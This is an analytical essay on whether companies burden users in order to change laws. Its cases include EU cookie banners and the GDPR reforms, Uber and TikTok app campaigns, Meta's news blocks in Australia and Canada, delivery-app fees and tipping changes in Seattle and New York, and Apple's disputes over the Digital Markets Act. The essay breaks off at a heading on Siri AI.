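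The Ponemon Sullivan Report concluded after the 2022 decision that EU regulators "now agree with" Ryan. The regulators agreed that the system was illegal, but the findings the report lists concern transparency, security and consent, not why the industry built the system that way. If Ryan means by "undermine the law" that companies kept tracking people behind a show of consent, the audits support the charge. If he means that they wanted the public to turn against the GDPR, the claim would need evidence such as internal documents, and his public statements don't supply any. IAB Europe called the accusations in Ryan's earlier complaint about its own cookie notice "unfounded and inaccurate".

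Others hold the law itself responsible. In *Is GDPR recharging cookie notice popups?*, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik asked whether every website would soon make visitors click away a pop-up. He reasoned that most sites had to inform people about the use of their data, which in practice meant asking before setting cookies. American critics of the GDPR have gone further, saying that it added annoyance and hardly protected anyone's privacy.

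This defence has some merit. If the law lets each site ask separately, someone who visits 20 sites that track will face 20 requests, even if every banner is short and fair. Lawmakers could have foreseen that an industry that depends on tracking would ask as often as it was allowed to. But this explains only the number of requests, and EU lawmakers did not tell companies to hide the "reject" button. In their 2025 paper, Nouwens and colleagues reject the defence more firmly, arguing that consent is a last resort in EU law and that the industry has stretched it to get around what amounts to a ban on most tracking.

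The GDPR took much of the blame for consent banners, whatever the companies intended. Nouwens and colleagues describe a popular story in which the GDPR is responsible both for the spread of banners and for the failure to get rid of them. This is their reading of public debate, not a survey result. It suggests that a law can lose its reputation without any company organising a campaign against it. Frustration with the banners has also worked against the industry by adding to calls from European data protection authorities and some members of the European Parliament to ban behavioural advertising entirely.

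### Fines, complaints and letters

The French regulator, the CNIL, started with some of the largest companies. At the end of 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook about €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one button but had to go through the settings to refuse them. (Bouhoula and colleagues put the Facebook fine at €90 million, probably by mistake, since Singh and colleagues put it at $68 million.) The CNIL had also fined Amazon €35 million, partly for processing personal data without prior notice.

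Meanwhile, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, was filing hundreds of complaints about banners, and Europe's data protection authorities set up a task force to coordinate their responses. According to Bouhoula and colleagues' summary of its report, the task force considered a missing "reject" button a violation and said that doing nothing can't count as consent. Some sites kept tracking people who refused and claimed a "legitimate interest", a separate legal ground in the GDPR, but the task force said that this could not replace the consent that the ePrivacy Directive requires.

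The effect of the fines is hard to measure. Singh and colleagues credit them with ending accept-only banners, but the 2025 study found no significant difference in compliance between countries with and without a history of fines. Nouwens and colleagues warn against concluding that fines don't work, because there is no complete record of fines and their analysis did not account for how large or recent the fines were. Comparing countries could also hide the effect of the biggest cases. If a French fine leads Google to change its banner across Europe, compliance improves even in countries whose own regulators did nothing.

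The British results are much clearer. In January 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out to check the country's 1,000 most popular websites. It had already assessed the top 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them (ICO, 2025). It checked whether a site set non-essential advertising cookies before the visitor had chosen, whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site used them without consent.

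The ICO (2025) reported that 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed their most recent test by December, but only 415 had passed without any intervention. The regulator wrote to the failing sites, opened investigations into those that didn't respond, and issued 17 preliminary enforcement notices. It also persuaded consent management platforms to make their banners compliant by default. Those platforms served nearly 80% of the top 500 sites, so some owners may have needed to do very little.

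This is consistent with the weak effect of guidance in the 2025 study, because Nouwens and colleagues collected their data before the British campaign and looked only at whether a regulator had published guidance. A letter that names a company's website and describes its faults is harder to ignore than guidance addressed to everyone.

The improvement may not have lasted, or may have been smaller than it looked. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* reports that a later audit found most of the UK's biggest brands had banners that blocked nothing, so tracking was running before visitors answered. The two reviews may have used different samples or counted different kinds of tracking. The regulator claims only that sites passed "at the time of testing" and plans to test them again.

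Of the 585 British sites that failed at first, 564 changed their practices, most of them without a formal notice. That looks more like companies taking what they could while nobody was checking than an attempt to discredit the law. A few large companies could still have had a strategic motive, since a company could pass all three checks and still show an irritating banner.

Enforcement also left the banners in place. A visitor to a compliant British site can now refuse with one click, but has to do so again on each new site. The regulator, the ICO, seems to recognise this limit. It says in *Our action on cookies gives 40 million people greater control online* (2026) that it is exploring with the government whether publishers could show advertising without consent where the risk to privacy is low.

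Some publishers responded to the demand for a "reject" button by making visitors either accept tracking or buy a subscription, a model known as "consent or pay". Singh and colleagues show a German site that charged €4 and a Spanish one that charged €36. The practice was still rare in 2024, when 0.24% of banners across Europe and 2.28% of those in Germany had a payment option.

noyb (2024), in a submission to the British regulator, argued that the whole point of the model is to make refusing harder. It quotes an industry source as saying that the demand for a "deny-all button" on the first screen had "prompted" publishers to introduce it. This is a rare case in which someone in the industry links a new burden directly to enforcement. But the purpose seems to be to protect advertising revenue that an easy refusal would reduce, which makes it an example of creative compliance if it defeats the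 GDPR's aim. Nothing in the quotation suggests that publishers wanted their readers to campaign against the GDPR.

### The attempt to get rid of banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules as part of the Digital Omnibus. A separate part of the package, on AI, postponed the high-risk duties in the AI Act. Under the cookie proposal, people could refuse tracking with one click, and a site would have to wait at least six months before asking them again. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would also make most sites respect a choice people set once in their browser.

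Banner fatigue was a stated reason for these provisions, but the Commission mainly argued for the package as a way to cut businesses' compliance costs, with promised savings of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"), calls the browser provision the only one in the package that was not mainly for companies' benefit. Public annoyance did help to put the consent rules up for revision, but more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, which would have been a long wait for a company that had burdened its visitors in the hope of reform.

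The lobbying over Article 88b is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the advertising industry wanted banners to bring down the law. Member state governments, negotiating through the Council, removed the article from their draft on 18 June 2026. Dachwitz reports that this followed intensive lobbying and names Google and the German government among those who wanted the article removed. The headline of *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) also says that Google lobbied the provision out.

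Google's opposition to Article 88b makes sense if banners are profitable. People who face a separate request on every site will accept some out of impatience, but a single browser setting could refuse them all. An advertising company may therefore prefer banners, even unpopular ones, to an easier way of refusing. Google could still welcome a reform that let it track people without asking, so its opposition doesn't prove that it is content with the present law.

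In September, 19 digital rights groups campaigning as "Kill the cookie banner" asked the EU to restore the provision. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that they consider it the only real simplification in the package, and that governments wanted to delay it. According to Rijo, the groups want browser signals to be binding for each company and each purpose, so that someone could allow one use of their data and refuse another.

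The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October without the browser duty. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said it would "simplify and streamline the EU's digital rulebook", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The governments still want fewer banners, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains, but without a browser signal they have to rely on sites asking less often or needing permission for fewer things. The second option would spare people some clicks by taking away some of their control. However, the Council decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

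None of this is law yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in October that the political groups in the European Parliament were still far apart. KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament must then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission, and it could still bring back Article 88b.

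## When have companies burdened users to change a law, and did it work?

Public annoyance with consent banners took years to get the law behind them up for revision, but Uber and Facebook each won concessions about a week after bringing their users into a fight over a law. In 2015, Uber got New York City to shelve a cap on its growth, and in 2021, Facebook got Australia to soften a law on paying for news.

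The best-known disputes of this kind include two campaigns against bills (by Uber, and by TikTok in 2024) and two withdrawals of a service (by Facebook in Australia and by its parent company, Meta, in Canada). In these cases the companies acted before the law took effect, so they were not complying with it. Only the food delivery apps in Seattle and New York were obeying a law that already applied to them. The Seattle case comes closest to strategic compliance, though the companies had an ordinary commercial reason for much of what they did.

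### Campaigning through the app

In July 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, was backing a bill to limit the growth of car services such as Uber to 1% a year while the city studied traffic. About 20,000 of the city's 60,000 for-hire vehicles were Ubers, according to Fortune (2015), so the bill would have let Uber add roughly 200 cars in a year.

On 16 July Uber put a "de Blasio" option in its New York app. Riders who chose it saw no cars nearby or a long wait (The Next Web, *Uber just threw some serious shade at NYC Mayor de Blasio*, 2015). Uber presented the display as a forecast of what would happen if the council passed the bill, according to Fortune (2015). The normal options still worked, so nobody had to wait longer. The forecast was exaggerated, because a cap on growth would have left all 20,000 cars on the road, and waits would have become longer only as demand outgrew the fleet.

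Uber made its intent clear by naming the option after the mayor while running television advertisements against the plan. Its general manager in New York, Josh Mohrer, said de Blasio was playing politics because yellow-cab owners were among the mayor's biggest donors. De Blasio said the city had to keep its streets moving. WNYC's *The Fight Between City Hall And Uber* (2015) reports both claims.

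The city gave way on 22 July, the day before the scheduled vote. It dropped the cap "for now" in return for a four-month traffic study, according to *De Blasio Drops Plan to Cap Uber's Growth, For Now* (Mays, 2015). *NYC strikes Uber deal* (Lemire, 2015) called it an "eleventh-hour deal". The button was only part of the reason. Uber had also staged a protest and released data on its rides, and Governor Andrew Cuomo had publicly supported it. In August 2018 the council froze most new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, but by then Uber had had three years to grow without a cap.

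TikTok's attempt in March 2024 went much worse. A House bill would have required its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app within 165 days or have it removed from American app stores. Two days after the bill appeared, TikTok showed users a message asking them to phone their representatives and "stop a TikTok shutdown" (quoted in Semafor). According to Fortune (2024), TikTok also warned that the government was about to strip 170 million Americans of their right to free expression.

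The message itself was a small burden. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* reports that the journalist John Herrman and some other users couldn't get past it without pressing the call button or forcing the app to restart. TikTok said people could close it by tapping an X or swiping.

Like Uber, TikTok was open about its purpose, and the dispute was over whether it was accurate to call the bill a ban. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024), the bill's sponsors replied that it left the choice to TikTok, which could stay if it cut its ties to ByteDance. They also accused the company of trying to intimidate members of Congress.

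Users did call, and some offices shut off their phones. That afternoon the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) called the margin highly unusual and linked it to lawmakers' anger. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the calls only exposed how far TikTok could manipulate its users, according to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*. Supporters of the bill already feared that a foreign-controlled app could steer American opinion, and the campaign gave them an example. Congress passed a version of the bill in April. TikTok got no relief until January 2025, when President Trump took office and delayed enforcement.

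### Taking the news away

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code was meant to make Facebook and Google pay news publishers. In February 2021, while Parliament was considering it, Facebook blocked news for its Australian users and told them it was responding to the proposed law. Startup Daily reported that the block also took down thousands of pages unrelated to news, including emergency, health, charity and government pages. Australia was just starting its Covid vaccinations at the time.

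This is the only one of the six cases in which internal company documents about intent have become public, and they came from people who accuse the company. In 2022 whistleblowers submitted documents and testimony to the US Department of Justice and Australia's competition regulator. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Deliberately Caused Havoc in Australia to Influence New Law, Whistleblowers Say* reported their allegation that Facebook had deliberately used an overly broad and sloppy process to choose which pages to remove. People inside the company had praised the result as a "strategic masterstroke". According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers described the aim in their complaint as "maximum negotiating leverage" over Parliament.

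Facebook said it had meant to spare government pages but failed because of a technical error, for which it apologised. It called any other suggestion "categorically and obviously false". But according to Whistleblower Network News, the Journal reported that executives knew the process was likely to affect government pages and social services.

Facebook's critics accuse it of timing the block to pressure Parliament and of taking down hospital and charity pages on purpose. The evidence for the first accusation is stronger, because it is hard to explain the timing any other way. As for the pages, executives could have known that a crude filter would catch them and recklessly accepted that risk because they were in a hurry, without planning to cause chaos.

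The block lasted five days. Facebook restored news after the government amended the code, as GZERO Media's *Meta makes good on news blackout threat* notes. One amendment required the government to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it, so Facebook might avoid the code by signing deals of its own. Parliament then passed the amended law, which was much less burdensome for Facebook than the earlier version.

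Meta tried the same thing in Canada, where its block has lasted far longer. The Online News Act of 2023 requires large platforms to compensate publishers for news. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for people in Canada, and told them in a notice that Canadian legislation was the reason. Google had threatened to do the same, but that November it agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year and kept its news links. A large platform could therefore deal with the Act without blocking news, though at a high cost.

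Meta says Canada's Online News Act misrepresents its commercial relationship with publishers. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told a parliamentary committee that the company would gladly bring news back if the government exempted it from paying, as The Logic's *New federal government seems more open to changing the Online News Act* reported. Meta's news block is a form of exit, since the company stopped offering what the Act makes it pay for. It has also become a bargaining position, because Meta has said it would end the block in return for an exemption.

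The government has softened its position slightly. In January 2026, *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026) reported that the government had "no intention" of repealing or changing the Act. Less than two weeks later, paNOW's *Ottawa remains open to deal with Meta to restore news to Facebook* (2026) reported that the government was in talks with Meta and that the United States had identified the Act as a trade irritant. By November, the culture minister, Marc Miller, conceded that the Act and a companion law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) interpreted this as a conspicuous failure to endorse the Act.

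The block was still in force in early November (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*). Reports emerged later that month that the government had been close to exempting Meta before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Miller would not discuss them (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal*). On 2 December, the Canadian trade union Unifor objected to any such exemption in a letter to Miller (Unifor, 2026, *Standing up for the Online News Act*).

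If Canada does give way, American trade pressure will probably be a bigger reason than user annoyance. Curran has said the trade talks will "very likely" settle the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, suspects this statement was itself a pressure tactic, and notes that Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025.

The loss of news has still given opponents of the Act an argument. A commentary in Policy Options (2026) says that short videos and influencers have largely replaced reported news on the two platforms. It calls for repeal even though it blames Meta for choosing to remove journalism. So a company may not need people to blame the law, as long as they conclude that repeal is the quickest way to get the service back.

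### Seattle's $5 fee

Seattle's minimum pay law for delivery drivers took effect on 13 January 2024. For each delivery, an app must pay the driver at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, and never less than $5. DoorDash, Uber Eats and Instacart responded by adding a fee of about $5 to every order in the city. Uber Eats and Instacart also stopped letting customers tip at checkout, and DoorDash began to suggest smaller tips.

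DoorDash called its $4.99 charge a "regulatory response fee". KUOW's *Seattle has a new gig worker minimum wage* quotes the app message announcing the fee to customers, which began "New Seattle regulations will significantly increase the costs of facilitating delivery". An, Garin and Kovak (2025) write in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, an economic study of the law, that the apps made these changes so that the law's costs would be "salient" to customers and drivers.

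The law did not require a fee, but the apps had to cover the drivers' higher pay somehow. The three economists, in a summary for Fortune (2026), put base pay at about $5 per delivery before the law and over $12 after it. The increase was about $7, so a $5 fee was not obviously inflated. DoorDash said in *How We’re Responding to Seattle’s New Delivery Laws* (2024) that the fee would help cover the new costs and that it was suggesting smaller tips to offset their effect.

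A Seattle resident complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the fees bore "no reasonable or logical relationship" to the companies' costs, according to GeekWire. Council member Tammy Morales said in a statement published by the Seattle City Council (2024) that the companies had refused to release information justifying the fees. She warned that if the council repealed labour protections whenever companies raised fees without explanation, they could "extort our political process".

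The best evidence of a political purpose is an offer DoorDash made in June 2024. By then orders had fallen, drivers and restaurants had complained, and the companies had lobbied heavily. Council President Sara Nelson had introduced a bill to cut drivers' minimum pay to about 33 cents a minute and 35 cents a mile. In *Seattle Council’s Inaction is Devastating to Seattle Businesses, Dashers and Consumers* (2024), DoorDash promised to remove its fee once the bill became law and the company's costs fell, and gave readers a way to contact the council. Instacart also promised to withdraw its fee. Kroman (2024) reported in the Seattle Times that neither company would say what it would do if the council amended the bill to pay drivers more.

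A company that adds a fee because of a cost can honestly offer to drop it when the cost goes away. But Nelson's bill would not have removed the whole cost. Take an invented delivery that lasts 20 minutes and covers 4 miles:

- Under the law, the driver earns at least 20 × $0.44 + 4 × $0.74 = $11.76.
- Under the bill, the driver would have earned at least 20 × $0.333 + 4 × $0.35 = $8.06.

The bill would have saved the app $3.70 on this trip, while DoorDash was offering to give up $4.99. DoorDash may have expected extra orders to make up the difference. The bill would also have let companies check drivers' pay over a whole pay period instead of trip by trip, which could have saved them more. The gap is therefore weak evidence at best, but it is consistent with DoorDash being willing to lose some money for a political win.

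The tipping change is harder to defend as a way of covering costs, because tips go to drivers. DoorDash and Grubhub kept tipping at checkout under the same law, so the law didn't force Uber Eats and Instacart to remove it. An, Garin and Kovak consider two explanations but say they can't tell which is right. The companies may have wanted the total at checkout to look smaller so that they would lose fewer customers, or they may have accepted lower profits for a while to turn drivers against the law. Taylor Soper, an editor at the technology news site GeekWire, similarly asked when talking to KUOW whether the fee was an economic decision or a political move meant to make restaurant owners and customers complain to the council.

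The campaign nearly worked. Nelson's bill passed its committee with four votes in favour and one abstention, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rollbacks to Seattle gig worker minimum wage law* (2024). Then councilmembers proposed amendments, and the Seattle City Council's *Vote on app-based worker pay legislation postponed* (2024) announced a delay. One member was also considering recusing herself because her husband's family restaurant had a DoorDash contract. In August DoorDash added a $1.99 fee to some long-distance orders, and its *An Update on Operations in the Seattle Market* (2024) blamed the council's failure to compromise. By then the company had spent more than $1 million fighting the law, according to Axios' *DoorDash spends over $1M to fight Seattle minimum wage law* (2024). The bill died quietly in late 2024, according to Barnett's *Despite Dire Warnings, Delivery Worker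 Wages Increased Under PayUp Law* (2026).

The public seems to have disliked the fees and blamed the companies for them. The Northwest Progressive Institute (2024) polled 647 likely Seattle voters just before the committee vote. Only 18% supported Nelson's bill and 60% opposed it, while 64% wanted the city to cap the fees that apps pass on to customers. But the institute ran the poll with Working Washington, a group that had campaigned for the pay law, and the question listed four drawbacks of the bill for drivers and only one benefit, lower fees. A neutral question would probably have found more support for the bill, though wording alone is unlikely to explain a 42-point gap.

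### Did the Seattle law do what the companies said?

The companies told the council that the law was sharply reducing orders and leaving drivers no better off. If that was true, their campaign was at least partly a fair warning. An, Garin and Kovak tested the claim with data from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their earnings. They compared drivers who had worked mainly in Seattle with drivers elsewhere in Washington State, from August 2023 to July 2024.

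For the more active Seattle drivers, total pay per delivery rose by $3.56, from $10.37. Lower tips offset more than a third of the rise in base pay, and tips fell most on the two apps that had removed tipping at checkout. These drivers also completed about 26% fewer deliveries a month. After the first month, the drop in deliveries cancelled out the higher pay per delivery, and monthly earnings were no higher than they would have been without the law. This was partly because new drivers arrived and competed for fewer orders.

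The Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion, using records that the five largest companies must submit, covering 92,801 workers. It found that completed deliveries grew by 3.2% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and that pay rose substantially. Average pay for all time online, after expenses, was $15.98 an hour, compared with earlier estimates as low as $3.17.

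These findings conflict less than they seem to. The city compared two periods after the law took effect, and the economists found the sharpest drop in deliveries in the law's second month, which falls within the city's baseline period. So orders could have fallen quickly and then recovered slowly. The companies didn't have to report data from before the law, so the city can't measure the initial fall, as GeekWire notes. The city objects that Gridwise users are a small, self-selected group who drive more than most.

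DoorDash estimated that it lost 590,000 Seattle orders between February and May 2024. But neither that figure nor the economists' results can separate the effect of the law from the effect of how the apps chose to pass on its cost. A $5 charge adds a third to a $15 lunch but only a tenth to a $50 dinner, so a flat fee probably discouraged small orders more than a percentage charge would have. The companies then made the lost orders their main argument against the law.

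Most of the pressure on the council came from restaurants and drivers, who lost business when customers ordered less. Customers could simply stop ordering. In a market that connects several groups, a company can burden one group and let another complain. Some of those complaints have outlasted the bill. DoorDash raised its Seattle fees again in 2025, citing the pay law and new city rules on removing drivers from the platform. In the same post, it said its average fees there were the highest in the country. Donovan (2026), in *Fed up with delivery costs, Seattle restaurant owner starts his own service*, reported in November that Uttam Mukherjee, who had spent years pressing the city to change its delivery laws, was setting up his own delivery service.

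### Hidden tips in New York

New York City began enforcing its minimum pay for delivery workers in December 2023, and the rate has since risen to $21.44 an hour. Uber Eats and DoorDash raised their fees and moved the tip request from checkout to a screen that customers saw only after ordering. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery App Report* describes this screen as "hidden deep within app interfaces".

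This time the companies were hiding a cost from customers. They moved the tip request to make the upfront price look lower, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026). Restaurant Business similarly describes an effort to soften the "sticker shock" of the higher fees. A company that wanted customers to resent the pay rule would have had little reason to make their orders look cheaper. The burden fell on drivers, who might have come to resent the rule, but no public evidence shows that the companies wanted that. The New York case also makes the innocent explanation of Seattle's tipping change more plausible, since Uber Eats made much the same change in both cities within about six weeks.

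Average tips on Uber and DoorDash soon fell from $3.66 to 93 cents after the apps stopped asking for tips before checkout (Bitter, 2026, *Uber and DoorDash delivery workers missed $550 million worth of tips*). They later averaged 76 cents, against $2.17 on apps that still asked before checkout (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). Because tips on those other apps held steady, the city attributed a loss of more than $550 million to the new design (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2026, *DCWP Report Shows Uber and DoorDash Drove $550 Million in Delivery Worker*). DoorDash called the city's report "flat out wrong" (Audacy, *DoorDash, Uber drivers stiffed out of $550M in tips, NYC says*). The sudden drop on only the two apps that changed their screens is strong evidence that the change caused it, although customers of different apps may tip differently for other reasons.

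The city kept the pay rule, and since 26 January 2026 a new law has required delivery apps to offer a tip at or before checkout, including an option of at least 10%. The companies sued before the law took effect. In July the City of New York (2026) reported that tips had gone up again, and Documented's *NYC Delivery Workers Earned $104M Extra in Tips Under New City Law* puts the gain at $104 million.

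### When it worked

The table shows the six cases and four conditions that might explain their outcomes. Whether users had a good substitute is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Type | Had the rule passed? | How long did the pressure last? | Did users have a substitute? | Was there one visible author? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, New York, 2015 | Campaign | No | 6 days | Yes, taxis and rival apps | Yes, the mayor | City dropped the cap, but froze licences in 2018 |
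| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | Exit | No | 5 days | For news, yes; for some public-service pages, less so | Yes, the national government | Government softened the law, which then passed |
| TikTok, United States, 2024 | Campaign | No | Committee voted the same day | Partly, other video apps | No, sponsors from both parties | Bill advanced 50–0 and became law |
| Meta, Canada, since 2023 | Exit | Yes | More than 3 years so far | For news, yes | Yes, the national government | Act still in force; talks about an exemption |
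| Delivery fees, Seattle, 2024 | Compliance | Yes | Most of a year | Yes, collecting food or ordering direct | Partly, the city council | Bill to cut pay died |
| Tipping screens, New York, 2023 | Compliance | Yes | About 2 years | Yes, apps that kept the old screen | Yes, the city | Pay rule stayed; city banned the design |

Timing fits the outcomes best. Both successes came before lawmakers had passed the rule, and no company in the table has yet overturned one that was already law. A plausible reason is that de Blasio could shelve a proposed cap in favor of a study, while Seattle's councilmembers would have had to vote publicly to cut pay that people were already receiving. However, TikTok also acted before its bill had passed, and lost 50–0.

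A company loses fewer users when the pressure is brief, though its brevity is partly a result of success. Facebook's news block in Australia was short because the government gave way. If Canada had done the same in August 2023, Meta's news block there would have been just as short.

It seems to have helped Uber that one politician was visibly behind the law, because the company could put the mayor's name on a button. TikTok had no such target, because its opponents came from both parties and backed one another. But visibility doesn't fully explain the outcomes, since Canada's national government was as visible as Australia's and has held out much longer. The lack of a substitute ought to make users angrier, but it explains even less, as Uber succeeded even though its riders could have taken a yellow cab.

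Six cases are too few to show which condition matters, especially as the companies were also lobbying, advertising or negotiating in most of them. Famous cases are also a biased sample. Journalists write about a mayor's name in an app or a blocked hospital page, but not about a surcharge that nobody noticed, so the table probably leaves out many dull failures. It also leaves out successes in which a company privately warns a legislator that it will switch off a service and the legislator drops the bill, because no user bears a burden.

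## How has the EU answered burdensome compliance by large platforms?

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 sets rules for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses need to reach their customers. It lets the European Commission object to how a gatekeeper complies, as well as to a refusal to comply. New York City took a similar approach when it banned the delivery apps' hidden tipping screens and kept its pay rule. Apple has tested the Commission's power more than any other company. The Commission has got Apple to keep a function it had planned to remove and has ordered it to open parts of the iPhone to rivals, but the Commission can't make Apple launch a new AI assistant on European iPhones.

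### Apple's first plan

The DMA has applied in full since 7 March 2024. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains the duties that Apple has fought hardest. Under Article 6(4), Apple must let people install apps from other stores or straight from the web. Under Article 5(4), it must let developers "steer" customers, which means telling them inside an app about cheaper offers elsewhere. Under Article 6(7), on interoperability, it must give rival products free access to any function of the iPhone's operating system that its own products can use.

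Apple's plan for allowing other app stores included a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 per installation, even for apps from a rival store. Apple counted one installation per account per year and exempted the first million, though the digital rights group EFF describes the fee as a charge per use. The developer of a free app with three million European users would still have owed Apple €1 million a year. EFF also complained that customers had to go through hard-to-find settings to try another store. Apple showed full-screen warnings to people who wanted to buy outside its own store.

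*Delay, depress, destroy* (2024), an article by EDRi, another digital rights group, called the plan malicious compliance, but the plan it described was creative compliance. The fees and warnings protected Apple's commission of up to 30% on most sales, so Apple had reason to want them whatever Europeans thought of the DMA. EDRi also accused technology companies of trying to destroy the "positive image" of the EU's digital laws, but through lawsuits rather than products.

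Apple's plan to remove web apps in the EU is a better candidate for strategic compliance. Web apps are websites that people save to the home screen and open like ordinary apps. Apple announced the removal in February 2024, arguing that the DMA required it to allow browsers built on other companies' engines, and that making web apps safe with those engines would take a new system that didn't exist. Fifteen days later, after talks with the Commission, Apple dropped the plan and kept web apps on its own engine, so a less burdensome option had existed. The Commission says the removal was "neither required, nor justified". Apple may have feared that favouring its own engine would break the rules, though the talks could have settled that before the announcement.

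### The call for repeal

Apple has also released several features late in the EU. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI functions, reached European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after its first release, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026).

In a message to its European users on 24 September 2025, *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025), Apple blamed the DMA for delays to Live Translation with AirPods, iPhone Mirroring (using a phone from a Mac) and some functions in Maps. It warned that the list of delayed features would probably get longer, and asked regulators only to "take a closer look" at the law's effects. In a submission to the Commission dated the same day, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the DMA and replace it with a more suitable law.

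If the EU refused, Apple wanted an independent agency to take over enforcement. It also wanted a general proportionality test that would cover users' safety and privacy as well as Apple's property rights. It asked the EU to repeal or completely rewrite the steering and interoperability duties, and to narrow the duty to allow other app stores so that Apple no longer had to permit downloads from the web.

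There is unusually clear evidence that Apple met two of the conditions of strategic compliance. It told its users to blame the law, and it wanted the law repealed. But neither document establishes that Apple held features back for that purpose, and Apple gave detailed reasons for the delays.

### Apple's security and privacy case

Apple's most specific complaint is about notifications. Apple could previously guarantee that a notification stayed encrypted from the sender's server to the device that displayed it. The Commission now requires Apple to let the iPhone decrypt notifications before passing them to another company's watch or headset, so that that company's app can handle them. Apple fears that developers will read messages or medical alerts and use them for advertising. It also worries about requests for a phone's Wi-Fi network history, which could reveal that someone had visited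 a fertility clinic or a courthouse.

Apple also objects that it can't restrict a function to a particular use. In 2020 it let certain health apps record which phones had been near each other, to warn people who might have caught Covid-19. It didn't give even its own product teams access to this function. Apple argues that, under the Commission's approach, a social network could demand the same function and use it to work out who its users meet.

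Apple also objects to other app stores and outside payments. It says it can't monitor apps for new threats once people install them from elsewhere, and it blames the DMA for the arrival of pornography apps on the iPhone. It also warns that people who follow a link to an outside shop may think they are still dealing with Apple, which could expose them to fraud, subscription traps and purchases that bypass parental controls.

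Apple says the Commission requires it to give rivals access on the day it launches a feature in the EU. Apple would rather launch first and design the safeguards for other companies later, because it can't always have them ready in time. This work also takes engineers away from other projects, and Apple has to give competitors the technology for free.

The Commission replies that gatekeepers may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of the operating system if they can justify them. It also says it consulted security experts and treated users' safety as a primary factor, which contradicts Apple's claim that the Commission considers security irrelevant. But Apple's criticism of the drafting has some merit. The exception in Article 6(7) covers the system's integrity and doesn't mention privacy, the one in Article 6(4) also covers security, and Article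 5(4) has no such exception.

Apple's security argument also serves its commercial interest. If rival watches and assistants work as well with an iPhone as Apple's own, people have one less reason to buy Apple's products. This conflict of interest makes Apple a poor judge of which restrictions are strictly necessary, even if the risks are real.

### What the Commission did

The Commission began by telling gatekeepers how to comply, through "specification decisions" that neither rule on whether a company has broken the law nor impose a fine. SCL's *European Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that the Commission opened two such proceedings on Apple in September 2024 and adopted both decisions the following March. One covers nine functions that connect an iPhone to other devices. It should let people reply to notifications on a non-Apple watch, pair other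 brands' headphones more easily and use alternatives to AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing service. The other requires Apple to handle developers' requests for access faster and more openly. Apple complains that the Commission investigated about 15 functions in only two months before proposing measures.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million, or about $570 million (Crouse, 2025, *Apple’s Feedback to EU Commission*), for restricting how apps steer users to outside offers. The fine was about 0.15% of Apple's annual revenue; the legal maximum is 10%. In June Apple loosened these restrictions and announced that a percentage of sales would replace the Core Technology Fee. Apple says it has to follow the Commission's reading of the steering rule while it appeals. In October, ARTICLE 19's *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) alleged that Apple's terms still restricted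 other app stores and interoperability.

The Commission rejected repeal within a day, with its spokesman Thomas Regnier saying there was "absolutely no intention" of it, AP reported. European consumer groups sided with the Commission in BEUC's *The Digital Markets Act is good for European consumers* (2025). Gallagher (2025) reported in October that Apple had challenged the DMA in the EU's General Court. The consultation Apple had answered was for the law's first regular review, due by 3 May 2026. That summer, Apple was still under the same interoperability duty.

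Some of the delayed features reached the EU without any change to the DMA. Apple Intelligence arrived before the call for repeal, and Live Translation with AirPods followed in December 2025, three months after its release elsewhere. The delays fit Apple's claim that compliance takes extra engineering, but the releases make it harder to believe that the law prevents Apple from offering such features.

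### Siri AI

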